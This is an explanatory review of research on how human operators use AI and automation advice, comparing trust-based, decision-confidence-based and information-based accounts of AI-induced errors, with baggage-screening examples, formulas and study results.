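Lee and See also say that an operator should trust a system as much as its capabilities justify. They call this match the calibration of trust, which differs from the calibration of a person's confidence in her own decisions. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Trust should also differ between the system's functions and change when conditions change, so a good match on average is not enough. Suppose a baggage system finds 98% of guns but only 60% of ceramic knives. A screener who trusts it moderately for everything will trust it too little with guns and too much with knives.

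Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend showing operators how the system has performed in different situations and revealing some of its intermediate results. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if operators can tell more easily when to depend on it.

### When operators switch to automation

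Lee and Moray's rule compares trust in the automation, *T*, with self-confidence in doing the task by hand, *S*. Operators use the automation when

*T* > *S*

and work by hand when *T* < *S*. Gao and Lee added a threshold, *θ*, because people do not switch back and forth at every small change. Someone working by hand switches to automation when *T* − *S* > *θ*, and someone using automation takes over when *T* − *S* < −*θ*.

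Suppose the baggage screener and her colleague can each let an automatic system search the images or search them by hand. Both rate their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 10, and *θ* is 1. Her self-confidence is 5 and his is 8.5, but they trust the system equally at every stage.

| Event | Trust | Her *T* − *S* | Her choice | His *T* − *S* | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
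| Start of the week | 7 | +2 | Automatic | −1.5 | By hand |
| System misses a knife | 5.5 | +0.5 | Stays automatic | −3 | By hand |
| System misses another | 3.5 | −1.5 | Switches to by hand | −5 | By hand |
| Engineers fix the fault | 5.5 | +0.5 | Stays by hand | −3 | By hand |

The two screeners trust the system equally at the start but make different choices. She also chooses differently after the first miss and after the repair, although her trust and self-confidence are the same both times. The difference between them is too small to make her switch, so she stays with whichever method she was already using. If her colleague then misses a knife himself and his self-confidence drops to 4, his trust exceeds it by 1.5 and he switches to the automatic system, even though his trust in it has not changed.

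Gao and Lee compared a model based on this rule with data from 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant. Within a four-minute trial, people tended to use automation either the whole time or not at all, which the threshold helps to explain. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in use across four conditions. However, Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data, and the model calculated trust from the plant's faults instead of using people's ratings. The rule can reproduce this behaviour, but the comparison is not an independent test of whether trust causes it.

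Other evidence fits the rule. In Patton's simulations of a warehouse and of a search for hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. In a driving study that Lee and See describe, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were more self-confident. They also report that, in one comparison, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, while students tended to be more self-confident. Results from students may therefore underestimate how readily trained operators hand a task to automation.

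The rule includes the operator's self-confidence, *S*, but not confidence in the decision at hand. *S* is the same for every bag a screener sees, however clear or cluttered the image. If her trust is also steady through a shift, the rule implies that she should treat every bag alike. Leaving out decision confidence was not a problem in the plant experiments, where operators chose how to run a pump over several minutes and had no single answer to be sure or unsure of. But a screener who receives advice decides about each bag separately, and may follow the AI on one and overrule it on the next.

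### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two kinds of failure misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Researchers still use these terms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene.

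The trust account holds that AI-induced errors happen because a trusting operator checks less. Suppose the AI gives a wrong verdict on 50 of 1,000 bags, and the screener would have judged 40 of those 50 correctly by herself. If she checks 70% of the AI's verdicts, and is as accurate when checking as when working alone, she accepts wrong advice on 12 bags that she would have got right. If greater trust leads her to check only 20%, that number rises to 32, even though the AI is just as accurate as before.

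In Lee and See's theory, trust influences how people interpret information as well as which information they look for. This could explain the strong form of automation bias, in which a screener who recognises the hairbrush inside the red frame may still assume that the system has detected something she can't see. If she doesn't notice the system's mistakes, nothing reduces her trust, so she may check even less in future.

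Experiments on monitoring offer some support for this view. Lee and See describe studies in which people with several tasks to do were poor at noticing failures of highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Highly experienced pilots had the same problem. But the two situations differed in workload, and excessive trust is only one explanation of the missed failures. As Lee and See acknowledge, checking takes time away from other work, so it may be sensible to look only occasionally at a system that seldom fails, even if some failures then go unnoticed.

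A more awkward result for this view comes from a study that measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. In one condition, people who scored high noticed 53% of the automation's failures, while people who scored low noticed only 19%. Lee and See suggest that generally trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular system. If so, a trusting personality does not lead to misuse the way overtrust in one system is supposed to.

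On this account, disuse results from too little trust. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and these often occur because designers forget how rare the event to be detected is. Suppose the baggage system from the earlier example, which flags 90% of bags with a prohibited item and 20% of harmless ones, screens 10,000 bags, of which 10 hold a prohibited item. It will flag 9 of those and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 220 is correct. A screener who stops trusting the flags may dismiss a correct one, an error that the AI failed to prevent but did not induce.

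Distrust can also sustain itself. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. Operators who don't use a controller have little chance to see it work well, so they have little reason to change their minds. Advice is different, because a screener who ignores the AI's verdicts can still compare them with the results of hand searches.

Two studies link trust to the use of automation in realistic jobs. Drzakowski gave 253 undergraduates a simulated airport screening task with an optional automatic screener, and those who trusted it more used it more. In *Understanding is key*, researchers observed experienced rail operators at four signalling centres for 90 minutes each and asked about their trust in the automated system. Groups who intervened to different degrees differed on some dimensions of trust. This shows that the link extends beyond students, although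 operators who intervene less may come to trust the system as a result.

### A test of the rule

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested Lee and Moray's rule more directly in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, using the length of vertical bars in pictures to decide whether a product was intact or faulty. Half the products were faulty, and the bar lengths for intact and faulty products overlapped, so some mistakes were unavoidable.

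After practising, the students judged 60 pictures alone and rated their confidence in those decisions from 1 to 5. They then practised with an alarm system, rated their trust in it on a similar scale and judged another 200 pictures with its help. The system displayed a green bar for "pass" or a red one for "sort out". Its cues were right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the rest. Half of each group was also told after every decision whether it was right, as everyone had been during practice.

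The table gives performance as d′, the measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart.

| | More sensitive system | Less sensitive system |
|---|---|---|
| System alone, d′ | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Students alone, average d′ | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Students with the system, no feedback, d′ | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Students with the system and feedback, d′ | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| Trust after practice | 3.35 | 2.53 |
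| Average confidence after working alone | 3.48 | 3.48 |

Students trusted the more sensitive system about as much as they trusted their own decisions, although it was much better than they were. Without feedback, they followed it too little and did not do reliably better than they had alone. This part of the result fits the idea that people underuse good automation because they trust it too little or themselves too much.

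The results for the less sensitive system do not fit this rule. Students trusted it clearly less than they trusted themselves, so they should have ignored it, but they followed some of its cues and did worse than they had done alone. The system seems to have induced errors even though they did not much trust it. No group judged the 200 pictures without a system, so fatigue may also have contributed.

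Following a weak system to some extent can be reasonable. Under the standard model behind d′, a student working alone would be right about 81% of the time. If the system's errors were unrelated to hers, she could reach about 84% by giving its cues a little weight. Students with this system were right about 79% of the time. The rule treats the use of automation as all or nothing, which suits a choice between two ways of running a pump but suits advice less well, because a person can weigh advice against her own view.

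Feedback improved performance with the more sensitive system, and students who received it followed the cues more. Trust ratings did not differ reliably with feedback, and confidence was higher with it (4.0 against 3.2 for the more sensitive system). This conflicts with the rule, which implies that feedback should have worked by raising trust or lowering confidence. However, those later confidence ratings are hard to interpret because they cover decisions that students made with the system's help.

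Students who trusted their system more after practice followed its green cues more (a correlation of 0.31) and performed better (0.32), but they were not reliably more likely to follow its red cues. Earlier confidence predicted none of these outcomes. The correlations cover all 80 students, and those with the more sensitive system both trusted it more and followed it more. Trust may therefore have reflected the quality of the system without affecting anyone's choices.

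Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that a comparison of trust and confidence was not the main explanation for how students used the assistant. They suggested that the students saw the task as teamwork. Students may have felt that they should make some use of even a poor assistant, and contribute something themselves even when the assistant was better. The experiment did not test this idea. It also did not test decision confidence, because students gave one confidence rating for a whole block of pictures rather than one for each decision.

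The students had about an hour's experience with the task. Wiczorek and Meyer expect the basic mechanisms to be similar in trained operators, who know their systems far better, but that remains an assumption.

### What the view predicts

If trust decides how operators use AI, then among operators who use the same system on similar cases, those who trust it more should check its advice less and make more AI-induced errors by accepting wrong advice. A comparison between systems could show errors falling as trust rises, because better systems earn more trust and give less wrong advice. Patton calculated a small average correlation of 0.15 between trust and use across earlier studies, which is a reason to doubt this view, but those studies did not count AI-induced errors.

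The errors should also fall when an operator's trust matches what the system can do. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a review for the US National Academies, reports that calibrating trust has not always been enough to improve performance. Calibration makes little difference when the operator and the system tend to fail on the same cases, because her own judgement then doesn't protect against the system's mistakes. The prediction is clearest when their weaknesses differ. If the screener is good at spotting ceramic knives and learns that the system often misses them, she should search for them herself and miss fewer, while continuing to rely on the system for guns.

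## The view that confidence in the decision comes before trust

Steady trust alone cannot explain why a baggage screener treats an AI's advice differently from one bag to the next, so some researchers look to her confidence in each decision. On this view, her use of the advice depends first on how sure she is of her own answer, and her trust in the system grows partly out of many such decisions. No single paper sets out the whole view, which combines a criticism of trust research with theories of confidence from psychology and neuroscience.

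### The gap between trust and use

The criticism comes from Drnec and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They reviewed decades of research on what raises and lowers trust in automation, and concluded that nobody had found a unique mapping from trust to behaviour. Knowing how much an operator trusts a system is not enough to predict whether she will use it. Lee and Moray observed operators who trusted the automation but still worked by hand, while studies by Daly and by Biros and colleagues found operators who overused a poor system despite distrusting it.

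Drnec and colleagues consider it an improvement to ignore trust and count what operators do, but they see two problems. Once an operator has followed a false alarm, it is too late to stop her. And a designer can learn from averages that frequent false alarms make people ignore alarms, but not whether a particular operator is about to ignore the next one. They therefore propose studying the "interaction decision", which is the operator's choice, just before acting, to use, follow or override the automation.

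They suggest that operators make this choice by weighing risks against rewards, and that researchers might detect it in advance from skin conductance, heart rate or brain activity. In 2016 this was still a long way off. The signals that portable equipment could pick up from the scalp came only a few hundred milliseconds before a decision. Brain scanners had detected some choices up to seven seconds ahead, but these were arbitrary choices, such as which button to press, made by people lying still.

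An interaction decision also differs from a decision about the bag, because the screener can be unsure whether to use the system and quite sure that the bag is harmless. Drnec and colleagues give a reason to look at the moment of decision, but they do not show that confidence is what matters there.

Studies of human advisers have found similar gaps between what people think of advice and how they use it. In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, older adults considered the advice less accurate than younger adults did, but gave it just as much weight. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor’s perceived level of trustworthiness*, people did not follow advisers more when the advisers' faces looked more trustworthy. However, a face is a poor guide to accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about trust that an adviser has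 earned.

Trust theorists can reply that they never considered trust the only cause, since Lee and See's theory also includes workload, risk and self-confidence. Drnec and colleagues themselves accept that trust is one influence among many. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that people discounted advice when they were confident in their first decision and had little trust in the advice. Together, the two predicted how much people discounted it.

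Confidence would fail the same test. In the study of older and younger adults, confidence before the advice did not correlate with advice-taking. Lower confidence went with more advice-taking only in an exploratory analysis that accounted for other factors. People who thought the advice was more accurate also used it more. The absence of a unique mapping therefore doesn't favour confidence over trust, and the case for confidence has to come from an account of how it works.

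### From evidence to action

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model mathematically how people judge their own decisions. A person forms an impression from the evidence and chooses the answer it favours. A second process then estimates how likely that answer is to be correct, using a second impression that only partly overlaps with the first. The impressions may differ because the brain keeps processing the evidence after the choice, or because some information is lost between the two processes. The model is "second-order" because it treats confidence as a judgement about a decision. In a "first-order" model, the choice and the confidence both come directly from one impression.

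Suppose harmless bags produce an average impression of −1 and bags with a prohibited item an average of +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The screener's first impression is below zero, so she answers "harmless". Her second impression has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. If it is exactly 0, it favours neither answer, but her confidence under the model is still 69%, because her answer is evidence that her first impression favoured "harmless". If her second impression is +1, her confidence falls to 34%, and she realises that she has probably made a mistake.

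The simplest first-order model cannot produce that 34%, because a single impression determines both the answer and the confidence. The chosen answer therefore always looks at least as likely as the alternative, and confidence never falls below 50%. Yet people often notice their own errors almost immediately. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews research on error detection and confidence and concludes that both depend on processing that continues after the decision. A first-order model can account for this if it includes new evidence that arrives after the choice.

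The second-order model also predicts that people learn something about their decision from making it. Two experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* support this. For a given level of performance, participants' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better when they had information about their own response.

Confidence then helps determine what the person does next. If the screener is sure, she can act; otherwise, she can look again or ask a colleague. If her confidence falls below 50%, she should change her answer. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* cites several studies in which people who were less confident looked for more information, whether or not their first answer was right. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that overconfident people ask for less advice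 from humans and AI.

Fleming and Daw's model contains no adviser, but an AI's verdict would fit into it as further evidence that arrives after the screener has formed a view. Agreement raises her confidence and makes her less likely to look again, while disagreement lowers it, perhaps by enough to change her answer. Trust still matters because it affects how much weight she gives the verdict. But a verdict given the same weight can reverse one decision and leave another unchanged, depending on how sure she was beforehand.

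### Learning whom to trust

Fleming and Daw point out that judging one's own decision involves the same calculation as judging someone else's. This suggests how confidence could also shape trust. The screener rarely learns whether a bag she cleared was harmless, so she can't directly check the system's verdicts on such bags. But she can compare them with her own answers, and the answers she is more confident in deserve more weight.

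Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who get no feedback use their own confidence instead. If a person is 90% sure and an adviser disagrees, the adviser has, by her estimate, only a 10% chance of being right. If she is 55% sure, the chance is 45%, so the disagreement should count against the adviser much less. In the simulations that accompany their experiments, trust moves a tenth of the way towards this estimate after each encounter. Trust that starts at 0.50 would fall to 0.46 if she was 90% sure, but only to 0.495 if she was 55% sure.

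A person could instead just count agreements, but this would make good advisers look worse than they are. If she is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and they judge independently between two options, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If she is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with her on 62% of cases. Even a perfect adviser would agree with her on only 70%. Better advisers agree with her more often, so counting agreements would at least rank them correctly.

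Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with volunteers in Oxford, who judged which of two boxes contained more dots. The boxes appeared for 160 milliseconds, and the software adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 71% of the time. Volunteers gave an answer with a confidence rating, heard advice in a recorded human voice and then gave a final answer and rating. One group heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other received no feedback on individual trials. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires, and they measured the advice's influence by how far it shifted people's confidence.

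In the first experiment, 46 people met four advisers, who were each right either 80% or 60% of the time. Two were always right when they said they were sure, while the other two's confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Even without feedback, participants were influenced more by the more accurate advisers and by those whose confidence was informative. Their trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically reliable.

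The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants on 80% of trials. She agreed slightly more often when they were wrong (83%) than when they were right (79%), so her agreement was a weak sign of a mistake. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement rather than accuracy. Accuracy had a small effect on influence, so stated trust again differed from use of the advice. Agreement affected trust even with feedback.

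The third experiment tested the role of confidence most directly. Its three advisers had the same accuracy (70%) and the same rate of agreement (58%), but differed in when they agreed, as the table shows.

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right but unsure | Agrees when participant is right and fairly sure | Agrees when participant is right and very sure | Agrees when participant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
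| Bias-sharing | 60% | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Unbiased | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Anti-bias | 80% | 70% | 60% | 30% |

Someone who only counted agreements would trust all three advisers equally, while someone who gave more weight to confident decisions would trust the bias-sharing adviser most and the anti-bias adviser least. The 23 participants without feedback did trust the bias-sharing adviser most, and she influenced them more than the unbiased adviser did. But her lead in trust over the anti-bias adviser was not statistically reliable, and the unbiased adviser came last. The 25 participants with feedback trusted the bias-sharing adviser least and the anti-bias adviser, who supported them when they most needed it, most.

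These results suggest that confidence affects trust, but the group without feedback was small and only partly followed the predicted order. A follow-up, *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), also produced mixed support. Across nine online experiments, 360 people got to know two advisers and then chose which to hear from. Without feedback, about 61% of choices in a dots task and 63% in a history quiz went to the adviser who agreed with the participant more often. But when one adviser was more accurate and the other more agreeable, participants showed no overall preference, though some nearly always chose the accurate adviser and others the agreeable one. With feedback, they chose the agreeable adviser only 17% of the time.

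Neither study tested trained operators or advice from an AI. Operators usually know something about a system's record before they first use it, so their trust may depend less on their own confidence. The risk of misplaced trust is greatest when an operator gets little feedback and the system makes the same mistakes as she does. A screener who confidently mistakes ceramic knives for harmless objects would come to trust a system that also clears them. In Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations, groups with a shared bias sometimes became more biased over time when their members received little feedback and chose advisers they trusted.

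### What makes an adviser useful

An operator can use her own confidence to decide when to follow advice, but she also needs to know when the adviser is likely to be wrong. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, a perspective article in *PNAS Nexus*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that an adviser's overall accuracy is not enough for this, and that its confidence must also distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

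One example is a doctor who reads prostate scans with an AI that is about as accurate as she is. On one type of scan, cancer appears as a bright patch in the outer zone of the prostate but as a dark patch in an inner zone. The AI might wrongly apply what it learned about one zone to the other. If its confidence scores drop when it does this, the doctor can rely on her own reading in those cases, but if they stay high, the scores don't help her, however accurate the AI is on average.

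The article draws on experiments by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people judged the contrast of visual patterns together. Pairs of similar ability did better than either person alone, and a model in which partners shared their confidence explained the results well. When one partner was much worse, combining their judgements hurt performance. Lee and colleagues propose that AI systems report their long-run metacognitive sensitivity as well as a confidence score for each case. They did not test this proposal or the prostate example, and they acknowledge that people may not understand such a report or use it well.

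Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, provide the calculation and the data. Suppose a person is right with probability *c* on every case and knows it. The AI is right with probability *θ*. The gap between its average confidence when right and when wrong is *s* standard deviations, measured on a log-odds scale. If she always follows whichever of them is more likely to be right, her final accuracy is

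*c*[*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *s*)] + *θ*[1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (logit *c* − logit *θ*)/*s* − *s*/2, logit *p* is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The first part of the formula covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second the cases where she correctly follows the AI.

A person who is right 57% of the time can reach 78% accuracy with help from an AI that is right only 55% of the time, if the AI's confidence is almost perfectly informative, with an area under the type 2 ROC curve of 0.99 (which makes *s* about 3.3). Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is right on 550, and its confidence is high enough for her to follow it on 521 of those. She also follows it on 21 of the 450 cases where it is wrong. She keeps her own answer on the remaining 458 and is right on 57% of them, or 261, for a total of 782 correct answers.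 If the AI were right 66% of the time but its confidence were uninformative, she could do no better than always follow it, for an accuracy of 66%.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people recruited online in the United States. Participants watched coloured dots for three seconds, judged which of four colours was most common, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score and could revise their response. Each person worked with one of five AIs.

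| AI accuracy | AI's area under the type 2 ROC curve | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate AI helped people more than three of the four that were more accurate, which is hard to explain if people follow a system according to its overall accuracy alone. However, an area of 0.99 is exceptional, and participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they had a good chance to learn what the scores meant. The benefit also depends on the person having some skill, because someone who is only guessing should always follow the AI, and then only its accuracy matters. Li and Steyvers did not measure trust, so a trust theorist could say that participants learned to trust high scores and distrust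 low ones.

### Three failures without excess trust

If confidence in a decision guides how people use advice, an AI can lead an operator into error even when she judges its accuracy correctly. The view predicts three ways this can happen.

**Agreement can strengthen a wrong first judgement.** The screener is 60% sure that a bag is harmless, and she looks again whenever she is less than 75% sure. An AI that she rightly believes to be 80% accurate also clears the bag. If she treats its verdict as independent of hers, her confidence rises to 86% and she moves on. But the bag contains a ceramic knife, which both of them missed because it looks faint on an X-ray. Her mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Without the AI, she would have looked again and might have found the knife. Correcting her estimate of the AI's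 overall accuracy would not help, because it was already right, though a trust theorist could object that she still trusted the AI too much on bags of this kind.

**The AI can lead her to decide when she would otherwise have held back.** She cannot make sense of another image and is only 50% sure that the bag is safe. Working alone, she asks a supervisor whenever she is less than 65% sure. An AI that she knows to be 70% accurate clears the bag, which raises her confidence to 70%, so she clears it without asking. If the AI is wrong, she has made an error that she would have avoided by suspending judgement. The loss of "I don't know" answers in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues would fit this pattern. On other bags, following the AI saves the supervisor's time, so accepting some of these errors is a reasonable trade-off unless the supervisor would have done much better than the AI.

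**She can abandon a correct judgement because she is unsure of it.** She correctly thinks that a third bag is harmless, but is only 55% sure. The same AI flags it. Her confidence in "harmless" falls to 34%, so she changes her answer. Yet she is right about bags like this one 80% of the time. If she had started out 80% sure, her confidence would have fallen only to 63%, and she would have kept her answer. In this case, a better sense of her own skill would prevent the error without any change in her trust.

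*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a study of AI advice on whether two photographs show the same face, found a pattern that could fit this third failure. People who gave their own answer first were less confident when they wrongly switched to the AI's answer than when they rightly rejected it. But they rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so the disagreement itself may have caused their doubts.

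### Does confidence cause anything?

Confidence may merely reflect the strength of the evidence without affecting what people do. A blurred image would make the screener unsure and, separately, make her more likely to follow the AI. Her low confidence would then predict her choice without causing it, so raising her confidence would not keep her from following bad advice.

Some theories of confidence are consistent with this objection. The review *Metacognition* describes a model by Kepecs and Mainen that equates confidence with the evidence for one choice over another. If that model is right, a researcher who knows the evidence learns nothing more by asking about confidence.

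Defenders can point to studies, cited by Fleming and Daw, in which brain damage or changes in attention affected confidence and accuracy differently. The experiments on action information also suggest that confidence draws on more than the evidence behind the choice. These findings count against the idea that confidence is a perfect copy of that evidence, but an imperfect copy could still have no effect on behaviour.

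The link between low confidence and information-seeking doesn't settle whether confidence comes before trust either. The link holds whether or not the first answer was right, but the strength of the evidence could still explain it, because a right answer can rest on weak evidence and a wrong one on strong but misleading evidence. Even Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment has this weakness, because it controlled when the advisers agreed but only measured participants' confidence and did not manipulate it. People were probably most confident when the difference between the boxes looked clearest, so they may have learned to trust advisers who agreed with them on clear cases without using their confidence.

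A stronger test would change people's confidence without changing the evidence or their accuracy, then measure whether they used advice differently. If they did not, confidence ratings might still help predict which operators will follow wrong advice, but training operators to be more or less confident would not prevent the errors.

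## The view that information and design explain errors better than attitudes

Some researchers doubt that attitudes best explain an operator's errors. They look first at what information she received, how much of it was new to her, and how the system presented it. For example, a screener may trust a system the right amount and still make an error because she misjudges how its evidence relates to her own.

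### Bolton's case against trust

Matthew Bolton, a human factors engineer, attacks the concept of trust as ill-defined in *Trust is Not a Virtue* (2022). Researchers have treated trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation or a willingness to depend on something, and sometimes as confidence or reliance, so two studies of "trust" may have measured different things.

Bolton also objects that researchers conflate trust with confidence and perceived risk. For example, a screener who says she doesn't trust a new system may mean that its verdicts are often wrong, that she is unsure of her own reading of the images, or that she fears being blamed if a knife gets through.

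His more practical objection is that engineers can't tell from a trust rating what is wrong with a system. Suppose screeners' average trust in a system drops from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. The system may be raising too many false alarms, drawing its red frames in the wrong place or responding too slowly, and each fault needs a different repair. The engineer has to find the fault some other way, and the trust rating adds little once she has. Bolton therefore wants engineers to work on reliability, transparency and usability, which they can change directly.

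This is a strong argument against using trust ratings to guide repairs, but a weaker one against trust as a cause of errors, because trust could affect behaviour even if questionnaires measure it badly. Lee and See would agree with much of Bolton's advice, since they too want designers to show operators how a system performs. When two equally skilled operators use the same system on the same cases and make different errors, the design alone cannot explain the difference.

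### Does the same charge apply to decision confidence?

Unlike trust, decision confidence has an exact definition, but the other two objections apply to it as well. Researchers often confuse it with self-confidence, and people's bets on an answer reflect their dislike of losing money as well as their doubt. An engineer also can't tell from a 55% rating alone whether the image was blurred, the bag was cluttered or the AI had just contradicted the screener.

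The best reply is that researchers can score confidence against accuracy, for example by using the results of hand searches to check a screener's calibration. They can't check a trust rating of 5 out of 7 this way, because no particular share of correct verdicts corresponds to a 5. They could instead ask the screener what percentage of the system's flags are correct, and score her answer. But that answer would be an estimate of the system's reliability, which in Lee and See's theory is one of the beliefs that shape trust, not trust itself.

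Scoring also makes confidence somewhat more useful for diagnosing errors. If screeners are confidently wrong about ceramic knives but not about guns, an engineer knows which images to examine, but not why the screeners misjudge them or whether the AI contributes to the errors.

### When two opinions rest on the same evidence

Even a reliable, transparent and usable system may give an operator no new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of AI advice as the value of the new information it contains minus the loss from using it badly. If the loss is larger, the person decides worse with the AI than alone.

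They give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After a single flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the same patient, and their judgements are independent given the patient's true condition, the probability rises to 83%.

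Now suppose that the AI has learned to look for the same sign as the doctor and always flags the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will be 83% sure that the patient has the disease, although about 14 in every 15 of these patients are healthy. She makes this mistake, called correlation neglect, even though she knows exactly how often the AI is right and has no mistaken opinion of it as a system.

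### A model of double-counting

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, develops this idea into a model of yes-or-no decisions. It treats evidence as a set of cues, such as the outline of an object in a bag or how dense it looks on the X-ray. Each cue has a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the cue is if the bag holds a prohibited item than if it doesn't. The ratios for the screener's cues add up to her total evidence, ℓ_H, and those for the AI's cues add up to ℓ_A. Positive totals favour "prohibited item" and negative totals favour "harmless". If both kinds of bag are equally common, ℓ_H is also the screener's log-odds that the bag holds a prohibited item, so a total of 0 means a 50% chance and a total of 2 means 88%.

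The model has three inputs. The human's capability, τ_H, is the average amount by which her evidence favours the truth, and τ_A is the same measure for the AI. Someone with capability τ who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.

It also needs two facts about the person. Her awareness of the overlap, α, runs from 0, if she treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, to 1, if she allows for the overlap correctly. Her trust, β, is a weight on the AI's evidence. It is 1 if she takes that evidence at full strength and lower if she discounts it. She then decides according to whether

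*w*_H ℓ_H + *w*_A ℓ_A

is positive or negative, with the weights

*w*_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A)/(τ_H − α²λ²τ_A) and *w*_A = βτ_H(1 − αλ)/(τ_H − α²λ²τ_A).

If α is 0, these reduce to *w*_H = 1 and *w*_A = β, however much the evidence overlaps. Her accuracy is Φ(*r*), where

*r* = (*w*_H τ_H + *w*_A τ_A)/√[2(*w*_H² τ_H + *w*_A² τ_A + 2*w*_H *w*_A τ_A λ)].

The last term under the square root accounts for the accuracy lost to overlap. When two opinions share evidence, they tend to be wrong together, so adding them cancels out fewer errors.

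Suppose a screener has a capability of 2, which makes her right 84.1% of the time alone. The AI has a capability of 0.5 and is right 69.1% of the time. She gives its evidence full weight (β = 1) and is unaware of any overlap (α = 0). If 90% of its cues are ones she already has, then

*r* = (2 + 0.5)/√[2(2 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.9)] = 2.5/√6.8 = 0.959,

and her accuracy falls to 83.1%. Meanwhile, her mean log-odds for the true answer rise from 2 to 2.5. The model also implies how sure she will be of the answers she gives. Her average confidence rises from 84% to 87%.

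| | Her accuracy | Mean log-odds for the truth | Her average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 84.1% | 2.0 | 84% |
| With AI, overlap 0 | 86.8% | 2.5 | 87% |
| With AI, overlap 0.3 | 85.5% | 2.5 | 87% |
| With AI, overlap 0.625 | 84.1% | 2.5 | 87% |
| With AI, overlap 0.9 | 83.1% | 2.5 | 87% |

In the last four rows, the AI is equally accurate, the screener gives it the same weight, and she ends up about equally confident. Only the overlap differs, and it determines whether the AI makes her more or less accurate. An operator can therefore become more confident and less accurate even when she trusts the AI the right amount.

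A more reliable AI does not necessarily solve this problem. At an overlap of 0.9, replacing an AI that is right 59% of the time with the one in the example would lower the screener's accuracy from 83.7% to 83.1%, because she would count more evidence twice. The AI would have to be right about 81% of the time before she did better with it than alone. Bolton's advice to improve reliability is sound for an operator who allows for overlap, but following it can lower the accuracy of one who does not.

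Kong and colleagues include trust in their model and do not argue against it or decision confidence. They show that less trust can protect an operator who neglects overlap. If the screener cut her trust weight to 0.2, the AI would no longer harm her. A trust theorist could therefore say that her trust was too high. But the same low weight would make her underuse good advice when the AI provided new information. The model's "trust" is also a weight in a decision, which makes it closer to reliance than to an attitude. A person might give advice little weight because she distrusts the AI, or because she doesn't understand what its output means.

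Both views use correlation neglect to explain errors, but they differ about where to intervene. On the confidence view, the rise in the screener's confidence matters because it stops her from looking again. The information view treats confidence as simply the result of adding up evidence, so its remedy is to change the evidence. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to supply what people miss instead of what they already know, which is related to designs that keep human and AI judgements independent.

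### What happened with a chatbot

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both 2024 models. The analysis covered 315 of the workers, who first gave their own answer and said whether they were not confident, somewhat confident or very confident. They then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer.

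The workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI, yet they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (0.285). Workers using GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. Those using Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

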